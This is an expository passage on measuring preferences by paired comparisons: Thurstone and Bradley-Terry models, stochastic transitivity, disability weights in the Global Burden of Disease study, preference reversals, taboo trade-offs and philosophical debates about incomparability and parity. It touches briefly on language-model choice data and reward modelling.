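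Pooling answers from several people can also produce a ranking that matches none of their preferences. In another of Bradley's examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. The first diet won one of its ten comparisons with one judge and seven of ten with the other. In the pooled scores, it came last and the diets did not differ significantly. But the judges differed significantly from each other, and the pooled order matched neither judge's preferences. Thurstone had warned that his law applies to a group only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features.

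### What the numbers measure

The zero and the unit of a fitted scale are both arbitrary. Bradley fixes the zero by making the values of γ add up to 1, while Thurstone puts one specimen at zero and uses its dispersion as the unit. Doubling all the scale values and dispersions in a Thurstonian model leaves every predicted choice rate the same.

The gaps are therefore measured in units of the chooser's own inconsistency. Suppose Tom picks A over B 80% of the time and Ruth picks it 99% of the time. In the equal-variance model, the gap between A and B is 1.2 dispersions for Tom and 3.3 for Ruth. Ruth may care more about the difference, or she may care the same amount but judge more consistently. We can't tell which from their choices between A and B.

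The same ambiguity affects comparisons between language models. Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, makes it choose its favourite more often. This stretches the fitted scale without changing how the model ranks the items.

Even for a single chooser, equal choice rates need not mean equal gaps. In an example from Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, the dispersion of the chooser's impressions grows by half from specimen A to specimen B, and by half again from B to C. B beats A 71% of the time, and C beats B just as often. Yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B, because the impressions of B and C vary more. A researcher who assumed equal dispersions would report two equal gaps. Thurstone's later paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* proposed a criterion for deciding when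 the data require separate dispersions.

### When the choices are nearly unanimous

The assumed curve matters little for moderate choice rates but a great deal for extreme ones. The next table shows the gap estimated under each model when an item wins a given share of comparisons. Gaps are expressed as multiples of the gap for a 75% share.

| Share won | Thurstonian, equal variance | Bradley-Terry | Dawkins |
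|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 99.9% | 4.6 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

A 99.9% share could mean a gap four and a half times as large as the one for 75%, or nine times as large. Researchers also need many answers to tell 99% from 99.9%. If a language model picks the same option in all 20 repetitions of a question, its true rate could easily be as low as 86%, which would produce such a run about one time in twenty. Lopsided choices like these are common. GPT-4o, one of the models that Mazeika and colleagues studied, gave its favoured answer 90.3% of the time on average.

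When A always beats Z, comparisons with other items can help estimate the gap between them. If A only narrowly beats B, B narrowly beats C, and so on down to Z, the small gaps add up to an estimate of the large one. This works only if a chain of contested choices exists. Hunter describes the mathematician Lester Ford's condition that, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must beat some item in the other at least once. If one group's items win every comparison with the other's, raising the winners' scores always makes the data more probable, so no finite scores are best.

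Items of different kinds can easily violate Ford's condition. Anna, for example, ranks the rescue of even one person above any sum of money. If she wavers between similar sums and between similar rescues, but never picks money over a rescue, fitting the model pushes the rescues' scores up without limit. This correctly reflects that rescues trump money for her, but it doesn't produce a usable scale.

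To keep the scores finite, researchers use regularisation, which penalises large scores. A simple way to do this is to add an imaginary win to each side of every comparison. If a rescue has beaten a sum of money 20 times out of 20, the count becomes 21 wins to 1, and the gap in log-odds is 3.0. Adding a tenth of a win to each side instead gives 20.1 to 0.1 and a gap of 5.3. Anna's answers give no reason to prefer either figure. Someone who extended her money scores far enough could also read off a price for a rescue, even though she would not accept any price.

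The same problem arises in training language models. Reward models, which score draft answers, use the Bradley-Terry form, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the two scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the human choices more probable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys this method and related ones. One of these, Direct Preference Optimization, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. It tends to overfit when the human choices are unanimous, because a wider gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one always fits those choices better. A variant, Identity Preference Optimization, addresses this by aiming for a fixed gap. The developer chooses the size of that gap, so it isn't evidence of how much better people thought the preferred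 answer was.

Raheja and Pochhi add that people's preferences among answers are sometimes cyclic, and that it is impossible to tell how many types of rater took part from comparisons of two answers at a time. Bradley could tell the roast pork judges apart only because he knew who had made each choice.

### Three kinds of stochastic transitivity

If every item has a place on one line, the choice rates for different pairs must constrain one another. Suppose a chooser picks A over B, and B over C, at least half the time each. There are three conditions that her choices between A and C might meet:

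- Weak stochastic transitivity: she picks A over C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: she picks A over C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: she picks A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates.

With rates of 80% and 70%, these conditions require her to pick A over C at least 50%, 70% and 80% of the time, respectively.

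The Bradley-Terry and equal-variance Thurstonian models imply the strong condition, and therefore the other two. In both models, the choice rate rises with the gap between the scores. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either.

A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item doesn't imply the strong condition. Let A and B be two sums of money and C a ticket to an opera that the chooser has never heard. Their mean utilities are 2, 1 and 0. The standard deviations are 0.2 for each sum of money and 3 for the ticket, because her idea of what the evening would be like changes from one moment to the next. She picks A over B 99.98% of the time and B over C 63% of the time. The strong condition would require her to pick A over C at least 99.98% of the time, but she does so only 75% of the time because the ticket's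 utility varies enough to often exceed A's.

These choices meet the weak condition, as they must in this model, because the item with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. They also meet the moderate condition. The choice rate depends on the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. The gap for A and C is the sum of the gaps for A and B and for B and C, while the standard deviation for A and C is at most the sum of the other two. The ratio for A and C is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios.

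*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) shows that this argument generalises. It proves that the moderately transitive models are exactly those in which the choice rate depends on the difference in utility divided by some measure of distance between the items. Thurstonian models with correlated utilities belong to this family. A chooser with rates of 80%, 80% and 60% would meet the weak condition but not the moderate one, so no model in the family could fit her choices.

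In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky called the weak condition the most general probabilistic version of transitivity and held that inconsistency alone could not explain violations of it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disagree in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). Someone with three equally common moods might rank three items A, B, C in one mood, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in the third. Over time she would pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. No single scale would fit her pooled answers, even though her preferences in each mood are transitive and fit a scale.

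### When one number per item is enough

The strong condition matters because it can rule out many models at once. In the 1960s, David Krantz and then Amos Tversky and Edward Russo studied a general condition called simple scalability. Choices meet it if each item has a number *u*, and the chance of picking A over B depends only on *u*(A) and *u*(B), rising with the first and falling with the second. The function can otherwise have any shape, and it need not depend on the difference between the numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, the equal-variance Thurstonian model and many others are special cases.

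If one number per item is enough in this sense, whichever of two items is chosen more often against one alternative must be chosen at least as often against every other. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, call this principle independence and credit Tversky and Russo with proving that it is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. (Simple scalability requires slightly more. If A is chosen over B, and B over C, more than half the time, the rate for A over C must be higher than both of those rates, not just equal to the larger.) So if strong stochastic transitivity clearly fails, changing the assumed curve won't make one number per item fit the choices.

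The opera ticket violates independence. It beats the larger sum of money 25% of the time, while the smaller sum almost never does, so the ticket does better than the smaller sum in this comparison. The order reverses against a third, much smaller sum, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The ticket beats this sum 63% of the time, but the smaller of the original sums beats it almost every time. No single number for the ticket could place it both above and below the same sum of money.

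The means still rank all four items correctly, since the item with the higher mean is the favourite in every pair. A scale can therefore predict which of two items a chooser will usually pick but not, on its own, how often she will pick it. In that case, the same gap between fitted means can correspond to different choice rates, because the rate also depends on how variable the two items are.

Bradley found that his model usually fitted data on food and consumer products well. When it didn't, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

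## What happens when people compare things of different kinds?

Health officials need to compare conditions as different as deafness and depression. The Global Burden of Disease study is an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each illness and injury. It compares conditions using disability weights, which run from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss of health equivalent to death). A person who spends ten years in a state with a weight of 0.2 therefore loses as much health as someone who dies two years early.

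### One scale for 220 states of health

According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten health experts produced the first large set of weights in 1996 by rating 483 conditions. The experts weighed groups of people against each other, for example by comparing the value of extending healthy people's lives with that of extending disabled people's lives. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* notes that this method drew a lot of criticism.

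For the 2010 revision, Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked the general public much simpler questions (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Each question briefly described two people in everyday language and asked which was healthier. The researchers surveyed 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people answered online. They then fitted a model equivalent to Thurstone's with equal variances to the resulting 379,492 comparisons, which covered 220 health states.

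They also fitted the model to each survey separately, using the 108 states common to all of them. Scores from Bangladesh correlated with the pooled scores at 0.75, and scores from every other survey correlated at 0.9 or higher. Schooling made little difference. In the Tanzanian survey, 35% of people had no formal education, while 93% of the online respondents had gone beyond secondary school, yet the two sets of scores correlated at 0.89. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* repeated the exercise in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* reports that the list had grown to 235 states by the 2015 edition of the global study.

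A high correlation across such a wide range of states doesn't require people to agree about every pair. They might agree that mild hearing loss is better than severe multiple sclerosis but disagree about how migraine compares with blindness. Salomon and colleagues accept that the overall pattern could hide differences over particular conditions. In *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) doubted that one universal set of weights necessarily represents the preferences of disadvantaged communities, so they ran their own survey in Lavender Hill, a poor area of Cape Town.

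Paired comparisons alone can't supply the 0 and the 1, because a fitted scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, and it makes little sense to ask whether a living person is healthier than a dead one. In one version of the online survey, respondents therefore judged which would do more for a population's health, a programme that saved lives or one that prevented a disease. These questions covered only 30 states. The researchers worked out how the answers related to the paired-comparison scores, then used that relationship to convert the scores for all 220 states into weights. The household surveys didn't include the programme questions, so the agreement between countries is about which states are worse than others, not how bad any of them is compared with death.

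Critics have long argued over whether the weights measure health or welfare. Salomon and colleagues chose health, partly because the same illness may reduce someone's welfare less in a country with disability insurance. But people may not separate health from welfare, or either from moral judgment. Dependence on heroin or other opioids received a weight of 0.641, higher than untreated AIDS (0.547) or the terminal phase of cancer without medication (0.519). The researchers suspect that naming the drugs led some people to express disapproval, or to think of other illnesses that drug users often have.

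Leaving something out of a description can matter just as much. Complete hearing loss received a weight of 0.033, so thirty years of total deafness counted for about as much as one lost year of life. The researchers wondered whether the weights for hearing loss were low because the descriptions did not mention anxiety or depression. According to *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, the 2013 global revision raised the weight for complete hearing loss to 0.215, and the Korean survey put it at 0.669, about twenty times the original figure.

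### Similar options are easier to compare

Early researchers on decision making assumed that people convert their options into a common currency such as utility. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) recount how experiments soon showed the limits of this idea. For example, people find similar options easier to compare, whatever the options are worth.

Debreu gave a well-known example in a 1960 review of Luce's work. A man chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony three times out of five. He chooses the Debussy just as often over a second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor. When offered only the two Beethoven recordings, he picks each half the time. If he can choose among all three, Luce's axiom keeps the odds at 3 to 2 to 2, so he should take the Debussy only three times out of seven. Adding a second recording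 of the symphony would then turn someone who usually chooses Debussy into someone who usually chooses Beethoven. He would much more likely choose between the composers first, still taking the Debussy three times out of five and splitting the other two-fifths between the Beethoven recordings.

Similarity also affects choices between just two options. In an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, a boy can't decide between a pony and a bicycle, and would pick each about half the time. A bell makes the bicycle slightly better, so he would nearly always choose the bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one. If a single score for each item determined how often he chose it, the bell would have to raise the bicycle's score a lot, and the bicycle with the bell would also beat the pony nearly every time. In fact, he would still pick the pony about half the time.

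Tversky and Russo tested the idea in 1969 by asking people which of two shapes had the larger area. People detected the same difference in area more easily when the shapes were alike, which contradicts simple scalability, the condition that one number per item is enough to determine the choice rates. In *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) found that options are easier to compare when they share many features or when one comes close to dominating the other, that is, being at least as good in every way. Both apply to the two bicycles. Measures based on these ideas predicted people's errors and inconsistencies in experiments.

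This is a particular problem for lists that mix different kinds of items. As with the opera ticket and the sums of money, no single set of scores will match all the choice rates, and the gaps between the fitted scores will partly reflect how easy the items were to compare.

### Choices that go round in a circle

Similarity can distort the gaps between items on a scale without changing their order. In 1969, Tversky set out to show that preferences can fail to form a consistent order. He used five gambles, each paying either a prize or nothing.

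| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| **b** | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| **c** | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| **d** | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| **e** | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances of winning as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in the chances hard to judge. He expected some people to ignore them and choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize. For gambles further apart, he expected the same people to choose by the chances, because the difference would be too large to ignore.

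Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Another described using almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When asked whether the rule might lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

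In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants using scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky kept 15 of the 36 students. About 31% of their choices among sets of three applicants were circular, compared with the 20% he would have expected if their underlying choice rates had met weak stochastic transitivity. None of the students had noticed that their choices were circular. Tversky thought the same thing happens outside the laboratory. Someone planning to buy a basic car for $2,089 might agree to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each adds little to the price. Faced with a total of $2,593, he might prefer the basic car.

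Researchers still disagree about how strong this evidence is. By Tversky's test, five of the eight students in the gambling experiment violated weak stochastic transitivity. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that the test was faulty, and found only one significant violation when they corrected it. *Transitivity of preferences* also argues that changing moods can produce such violations without any intransitive ranking.

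Changing moods can't explain every pattern, however. One of the eight students picked d over e all 20 times, and so presumably ranked d above e in every mood. Whenever this student ranked a above d, transitivity would also put a above e. The student picked a over d 60% of the time, so should have picked a over e at least that often, but did so only 25% of the time. By the test in *Transitivity of preferences*, only this student's choices clearly rule out a changing but transitive ranking, though one other student is a borderline case. The paper also examines 107 data sets that pool choices from many people, and only four contain significant violations, no more than chance would produce.

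*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) gives Tversky more support. It compared transitive and intransitive models using his data and four replications with a total of 116 participants. An intransitive model did best for six of his eight students. For three of those six, there was also strong evidence against the possibility that their rankings changed but were always transitive. But *Risky decision making testing for violations of transitivity* cites several recent attempts that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

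Even if the pattern is real, it may not be common. Tversky selected people who were prone to it and spaced the gambles to bring it out. When he tested different spacings on 36 new students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when neighbouring gambles differed more in their chances of winning.

### Choosing one option and paying more for the other

People can also reverse their preferences when the form of the question changes. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein had people choose between paired bets and later price each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier one a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing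 $2. On average, each pays about $3.95.

Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first of the three experiments, published in 1971, 127 of the 173 participants did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The psychologists proposed that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. When people choose, they give less weight to the prize and more to the chance of winning.

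The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that people were not taking the task seriously, and repeated it in 1979 with better controls. With no money at stake, people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time. The figure rose to 70% when real money was at stake.

A researcher could fit one scale to the choices and another to the prices, and get a good fit both times with the bets in opposite orders. More answers of either type wouldn't show which order is the person's real preference, or whether there is one. The disability weights could have the same problem, because they combine answers about who is healthier with answers about which programme does more good. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, kept the paired comparisons but used a different statistical method to place the results on the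 0-to-1 scale.

### Refusing to trade

Some people refuse to make such comparisons, especially between money and something they consider sacred. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls trading one for the other a taboo trade-off. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys who both needed a transplant, they thought better of him for taking his time.

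Economists meet similar resistance when they ask people how much they would pay to protect a river or a species. Governments use such surveys to value things that nobody buys or sells. Some people who plainly care about the river answer "nothing" and, when asked why, say that the polluter should pay or that nature shouldn't have a price. Analysts call these protest answers and usually discard them. This makes the average easier to interpret, but the average then describes only people who were willing to make the trade.

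People who do name a sum may pay little attention to how much they are buying. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. That is 4 cents per bird in the first case and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last, so there is no stable exchange rate between money and birds. Richard Carson, who defends such surveys, objected that the questions also gave the numbers as shares of the bird population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", which made them sound almost the same. He also pointed to many other surveys in which people offered more money for a larger benefit.

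Someone who refuses to trade may still have a preference. A woman who says no sum could buy her kidney may value it above any amount of money. She may think it wrong to sell organs, whatever she would privately prefer. Or she may be holding out for a better offer. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people often softened their absolute refusals when asked to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was very small or unlikely, so at least some of them had overstated their position.

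Bargaining doesn't explain every case. In a study published in 2007 by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues, Israeli settlers and Palestinians considered proposed peace deals. Adding money to a deal increased opposition among those who regarded the disputed issues as sacred, whereas someone holding out for a higher price should have welcomed it. These people clearly preferred the deal without money to the deal with it. This is a problem for a single scale because a sum of money with a positive value on its own made the package worse. Experiments that let people decline or delay a choice can help distinguish a missing preference from a moral objection.

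### When one scale has worked

People's comparisons of unlike things have fitted a single scale best when the question specifies a criterion, such as health in "Which person is healthier?" The choice of criterion matters a great deal. The disability weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the previous global estimates to 0.20 in the 2010 study, and Salomon and colleagues think this may be partly because the 2010 study asked about health instead of welfare.

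Keeping to one form of question and one way of presenting the options also helps. Tversky compared two kinds of election campaign. If each candidate appears alone and covers every issue, voters are more likely to form an overall impression of each one and then compare the impressions. If the candidates debate one issue at a time, voters are more likely to compare them on each issue and add up the advantages. These two ways of comparing candidates can produce different winners, and only the first guarantees a transitive ranking.

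People are more consistent when the options differ in few ways. Tversky proved this for choosers who judge the difference on each feature and then add up the results. If the options differ in only one feature, the choices are always transitive. With two features, they are transitive only if the choosers treat differences on both in the same way, apart from a change of unit. With three or more, the weight they give a difference must be strictly proportional to its size. A car buyer who treats small price differences as negligible breaks this last rule, so they will have circular preferences over some set of cars.

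To keep the differences manageable, Salomon and colleagues limited the household surveys to health states they could describe in 35 words or fewer. They acknowledge that these short descriptions may have made people seem to agree more than they do, because people could not disagree about the importance of symptoms that the descriptions left out.

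## Can two options be neither better, worse nor equal?

Savage's boy still couldn't choose between the pony and the bicycle when the bicycle had a bell. Perhaps this only tells us something about the boy. But many philosophers think that options themselves can be like this, so that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Chang named their main argument the small improvement argument. Here it is for Raz's choice between a career in law and one in music:

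1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The same legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is not better than the musical career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the better-paid legal career would be better than the musical career.
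5. Therefore the original careers are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) show that the conclusion follows from the first three steps, given that "at least as good as" is transitive. Extra pay surely improves a legal career, so anyone who rejects the conclusion will probably have to reject step 1 or step 3.

The argument was originally about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In that form, it shows only that someone has a preferential gap. That is not enough for the argument about value, because a woman might be unable to decide between two careers even though one is in fact better.

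Chang calls the respect in which we compare two things the covering consideration. If it doesn't apply to them, there is no comparison to succeed or fail. For example, the number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than a dream. Chang also thinks that the covering consideration must be a substantive value, not just "value" in general. A doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day, but works 16 so that she has time for fine meals, has not misjudged the value of life, even though it seems obvious that human life matters more than good food. Several values matter in her choice, and together they recommend a balance. In the careers example, the covering consideration might be how well each career would make the woman's life go. The small improvement argument is meant to hold even when everyone agrees on the covering consideration.

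### Incomparable, or on a par?

Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable, with no positive value relation between them. This takes all three judgments at face value. A natural explanation for the incomparability is that nothing seems to determine how much income makes up for a given loss of artistic satisfaction. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point about evidence in 1921. Suppose one set of experiments is larger, a second varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and a third supports a wider generalisation. Keynes thought there was no answer to which generalisation was the most probable.

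But a successful legal career is surely better than a musical career spent failing auditions, even though the same values are at stake. So a difference in kind doesn't always prevent comparison. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead for a fourth value relation, parity. Her chaining argument compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that it seems wrong to call them equally creative. Now imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang claims that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. Mozart is therefore also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since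 neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, Chang concludes that they must be on a par.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". Similar reasoning would prove that a man with no hair isn't bald, because losing one hair never seems to make a man bald. Chang argues that "comparable with" isn't vague. But if it is precise, comparability could end at an exact point in the series of sculptors, and we would need another reason to believe that it doesn't.

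Parity is also hard to define. Chang suggests that the difference between two items on a par has a size but no direction, like the 345 air miles between London and Glasgow. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, replies that distance is not something one city has more of than another. When two things differ in a property they do have, such as length or price, one has more of it.

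Carlson defines parity using only "better than". Suppose we improve the legal career in small steps until it is still not better than the musical career, but any career better than it would be better than the musical one. Carlson calls this improved legal career "almost better" than the musical one. Two items are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third item is better than one and almost better than the other. (A mirror-image condition covers items that are worse.) The original legal career is then on a par with the musical career, because the improved legal career is better than the original and almost better than the musical one. The definition shows why parity isn't transitive. Law can be on a par with music, and music with better-paid law, while better-paid law is better than law. The definition makes parity much clearer, but Carlson does not claim that any two things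 are on a par.

### Rough equality and permissible preferences

Griffin and Parfit had already proposed something similar, which they called rough equality. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist are competing for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but it doesn't follow that he is better than the Novelist. Parfit thought we can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a novelist. He later insisted that this imprecision doesn't come from vague concepts, and that it would remain even if we knew all the facts.

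This fits the way people talk about books. But in everyday speech, two things are roughly equal when they are exactly equal or one is slightly better, so "roughly equal" doesn't obviously describe anything new. Parfit must have meant something else, but it is unclear what. Chang reads him as saying that one writer is better, though not by any definite amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his notion too elusive to distinguish precisely from parity.

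Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity in terms of rational preferences. One thing is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it. Two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. One reasonable person can therefore prefer law while another prefers music, and a small raise for lawyers need not change the second person's mind. But both must prefer the better-paid legal career to the original one. On this account, all three premises of the small improvement argument are true, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone having unusual attitudes.

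The approach allows many more relations than Chang's four. Someone comparing two items can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent or have no preference. At least one of these four attitudes must be permissible, which leaves 15 possible combinations. Rabinowicz accepts that some of them may never occur.

Suppose the only permissible attitudes are preferring law to music and being indifferent between them. On Rabinowicz's analysis, law is then at least as good as music, and music is not at least as good as law, yet law isn't better because nobody is required to prefer it. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result, but Dorr and colleagues think it is a reason to reject his analysis.

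### Is "better" just vague?

Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Perhaps "better than" has borderline cases too. On this view, which John Broome defends, law is either better than music, worse or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. A small raise doesn't settle the question, just as one more hair doesn't settle whether a borderline man is bald. The view assumes little that is new, since nearly everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague.

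Broome also argues, more ambitiously, that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle. Applied to the careers, the principle implies that if music is not better than law, and it is not determinately false that law is better than music, then law is better than music.

Suppose there is a range of legal salaries at which neither career is better, and that law is better at any salary above this range. The top of the range is presumably vague, so at some salary it is indeterminate whether law is better or neither is. In both cases, music is not better. The collapsing principle then implies that law is better, so this salary isn't a borderline case. The range would therefore need a sharp edge, which is hard to believe.

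Broome's collapsing principle has counterexamples. Dorr and colleagues describe a bronze statue while someone is soldering a new bronze crown onto it, when it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it isn't determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The collapsing principle then implies that the statue is heavier, so it must already include some of the crown. But it also implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue, so the statue can't include all of the crown. The statue would therefore have to include only part of the crown, which it clearly doesn't.

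This undermines Broome's proof, but vagueness could still be the right explanation of the hard cases. Chang thinks it isn't. If a man is borderline bald, she says, we can call him bald or not as we please, but when people disagree about a hard comparison, there is a further question of who is right, which an arbitrary ruling wouldn't answer. Dorr and colleagues reply that the line between good careers and the rest is as vague as any, yet disagreements about where it falls seem just as substantive as disagreements about hard comparisons.

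### A ranking that nobody knows

One career may also be better without our knowing which. People choosing a career know little about how it will turn out. Suppose a woman thinks that law and music each have an even chance of being the much better choice for her. A slightly higher salary in law would hardly change those odds, so she would be no more willing to say that law is better than music. This explains why steps 1 and 3 seem true even if one of them is false.

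It is hard to explain what would make the hidden ranking correct. There would have to be a fact about exactly how much income outweighs a given loss of artistic satisfaction. Parfit denied that there are such facts about, for example, two painful ordeals that differ greatly in length and intensity. Dorr and colleagues answer that an exact trade-off is no harder to believe in than an exact salary, down to the cent, at which a career becomes good.

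They also argue that some ranking must exist because of what comparative words mean. If someone says that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we naturally infer that Kyle's is better. If the papers were incommensurable, the first statement would be true and the second false. Yet the inference seems perfectly safe, and just as safe with other comparatives, including made-up ones.

Their second argument starts from the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. They consider a long series of musical careers, each paying $10 a year less than the one before, that starts with good careers and ends with ones that aren't good. Believers in incommensurability should expect that, for any two neighbours in the series, some legal career is neither better nor worse than either of them. But at some point in the series, a good career is followed by one that isn't good. If a legal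 career is good, it is better than the second of these, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the first. So there is no such legal career for this pair.

Believers in incomparability could reply that the line is a special case, but there are similar lines for "very good" and "extremely good", and it would be strange if legal and musical careers became easier to compare at each of them. They could also reject the principle. Perhaps one career can just count as good, and another just fall short, without the first being better. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to this second argument and maintains that incomparability is possible.

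Ordinary language gives mixed evidence. It sounds fine to say that neither George Carlin nor Richard Pryor was funnier, but that they weren't equally funny. Dorr and colleagues compare this to saying that someone isn't bald but isn't not bald either, where "not" loosely means "not definitely". They also suggest that we often use "equally good" loosely. A hiring committee may call two CVs equally good without meaning that one more teaching job would have made either CV the better one. Both suggestions are plausible, but the appeal to ordinary speech then depends on treating some of it as loose talk.

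### Refusing to compare

People in Tetlock's experiments disapproved of even thinking hard about a taboo trade-off. Some philosophers would say there is good reason for this reaction, because refusing to compare certain things is part of valuing them properly.

Raz imagines someone offering us a large sum of money to leave our spouse for a month. We would be indignant, and he thinks this is partly because we believe that companionship and money are incommensurable. In his view, only people who believe this are capable of companionship. He denies that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. He thinks such people have chosen another kind of life, which may be fulfilling in many ways but leaves no room for companionship.

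Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. She also objects that our attitudes are asymmetric. If friendship is incomparable with money, then money is equally incomparable with friendship. But people who would never sell a friendship might gladly buy one if they could. This suggests that friendship is better than money, at least up to some very large sum. Chang calls this "emphatic comparability". It explains the refusal to sell without assuming that friendship and money can't be compared. But it doesn't make the indignation unreasonable, since someone can rank a friendship above money and still object to being asked for a price.

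Elizabeth Anderson argues that a judgment about which of two goods is better overall has no truth value if comparing them would serve no practical purpose. Ranking every work of art, for example, would be boring and foolish. On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to follow a whim rather than rank the options. And if the only way to save your dying mother were to give up a friendship, you would think about what you owed to each person, not about which relationship had more value.

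Chang replies that we sometimes do need to compare such goods. A museum that can afford only one painting has a reason to compare two, even if it would be silly to rank them all. She also thinks that few choices are like the free Sunday. As for the mother and the friend, she says Anderson wrongly assumes that two goods must share some valuable property to be comparable. Even if Anderson is right, Anderson's conclusion is closer to Broome's than to Raz's, because it is that "one good is better" is neither true nor false, rather than false.

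### Swapping your way to a worse career

If neither of two options is worse than the other, it seems permissible to choose either. Amartya Sen's account of rational choice allows this, since it requires only that we choose something no worse than the alternatives. But a series of permissible choices can leave a person worse off:

1. A woman chooses a career in music over one in law.
2. She swaps it for a slightly worse legal career, which is incommensurable with her musical career.
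3. She swaps that for another musical career, slightly worse than her first and incommensurable with the legal one.
4. She pays a small fee to return to her first musical career, which is clearly better than the second.

She is back where she started, without the fee, and could go round again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

This couldn't happen if the careers had a complete ranking, because one of the two swaps would be a mistake. If the legal career in step 2 is worse than her first musical career, she shouldn't take it. If it is at least as good, it must be better than her second musical career, and she shouldn't make the swap in step 3. Someone who thinks "better" is merely vague can therefore say that she made a mistake at one of the two steps, though it is indeterminate which.

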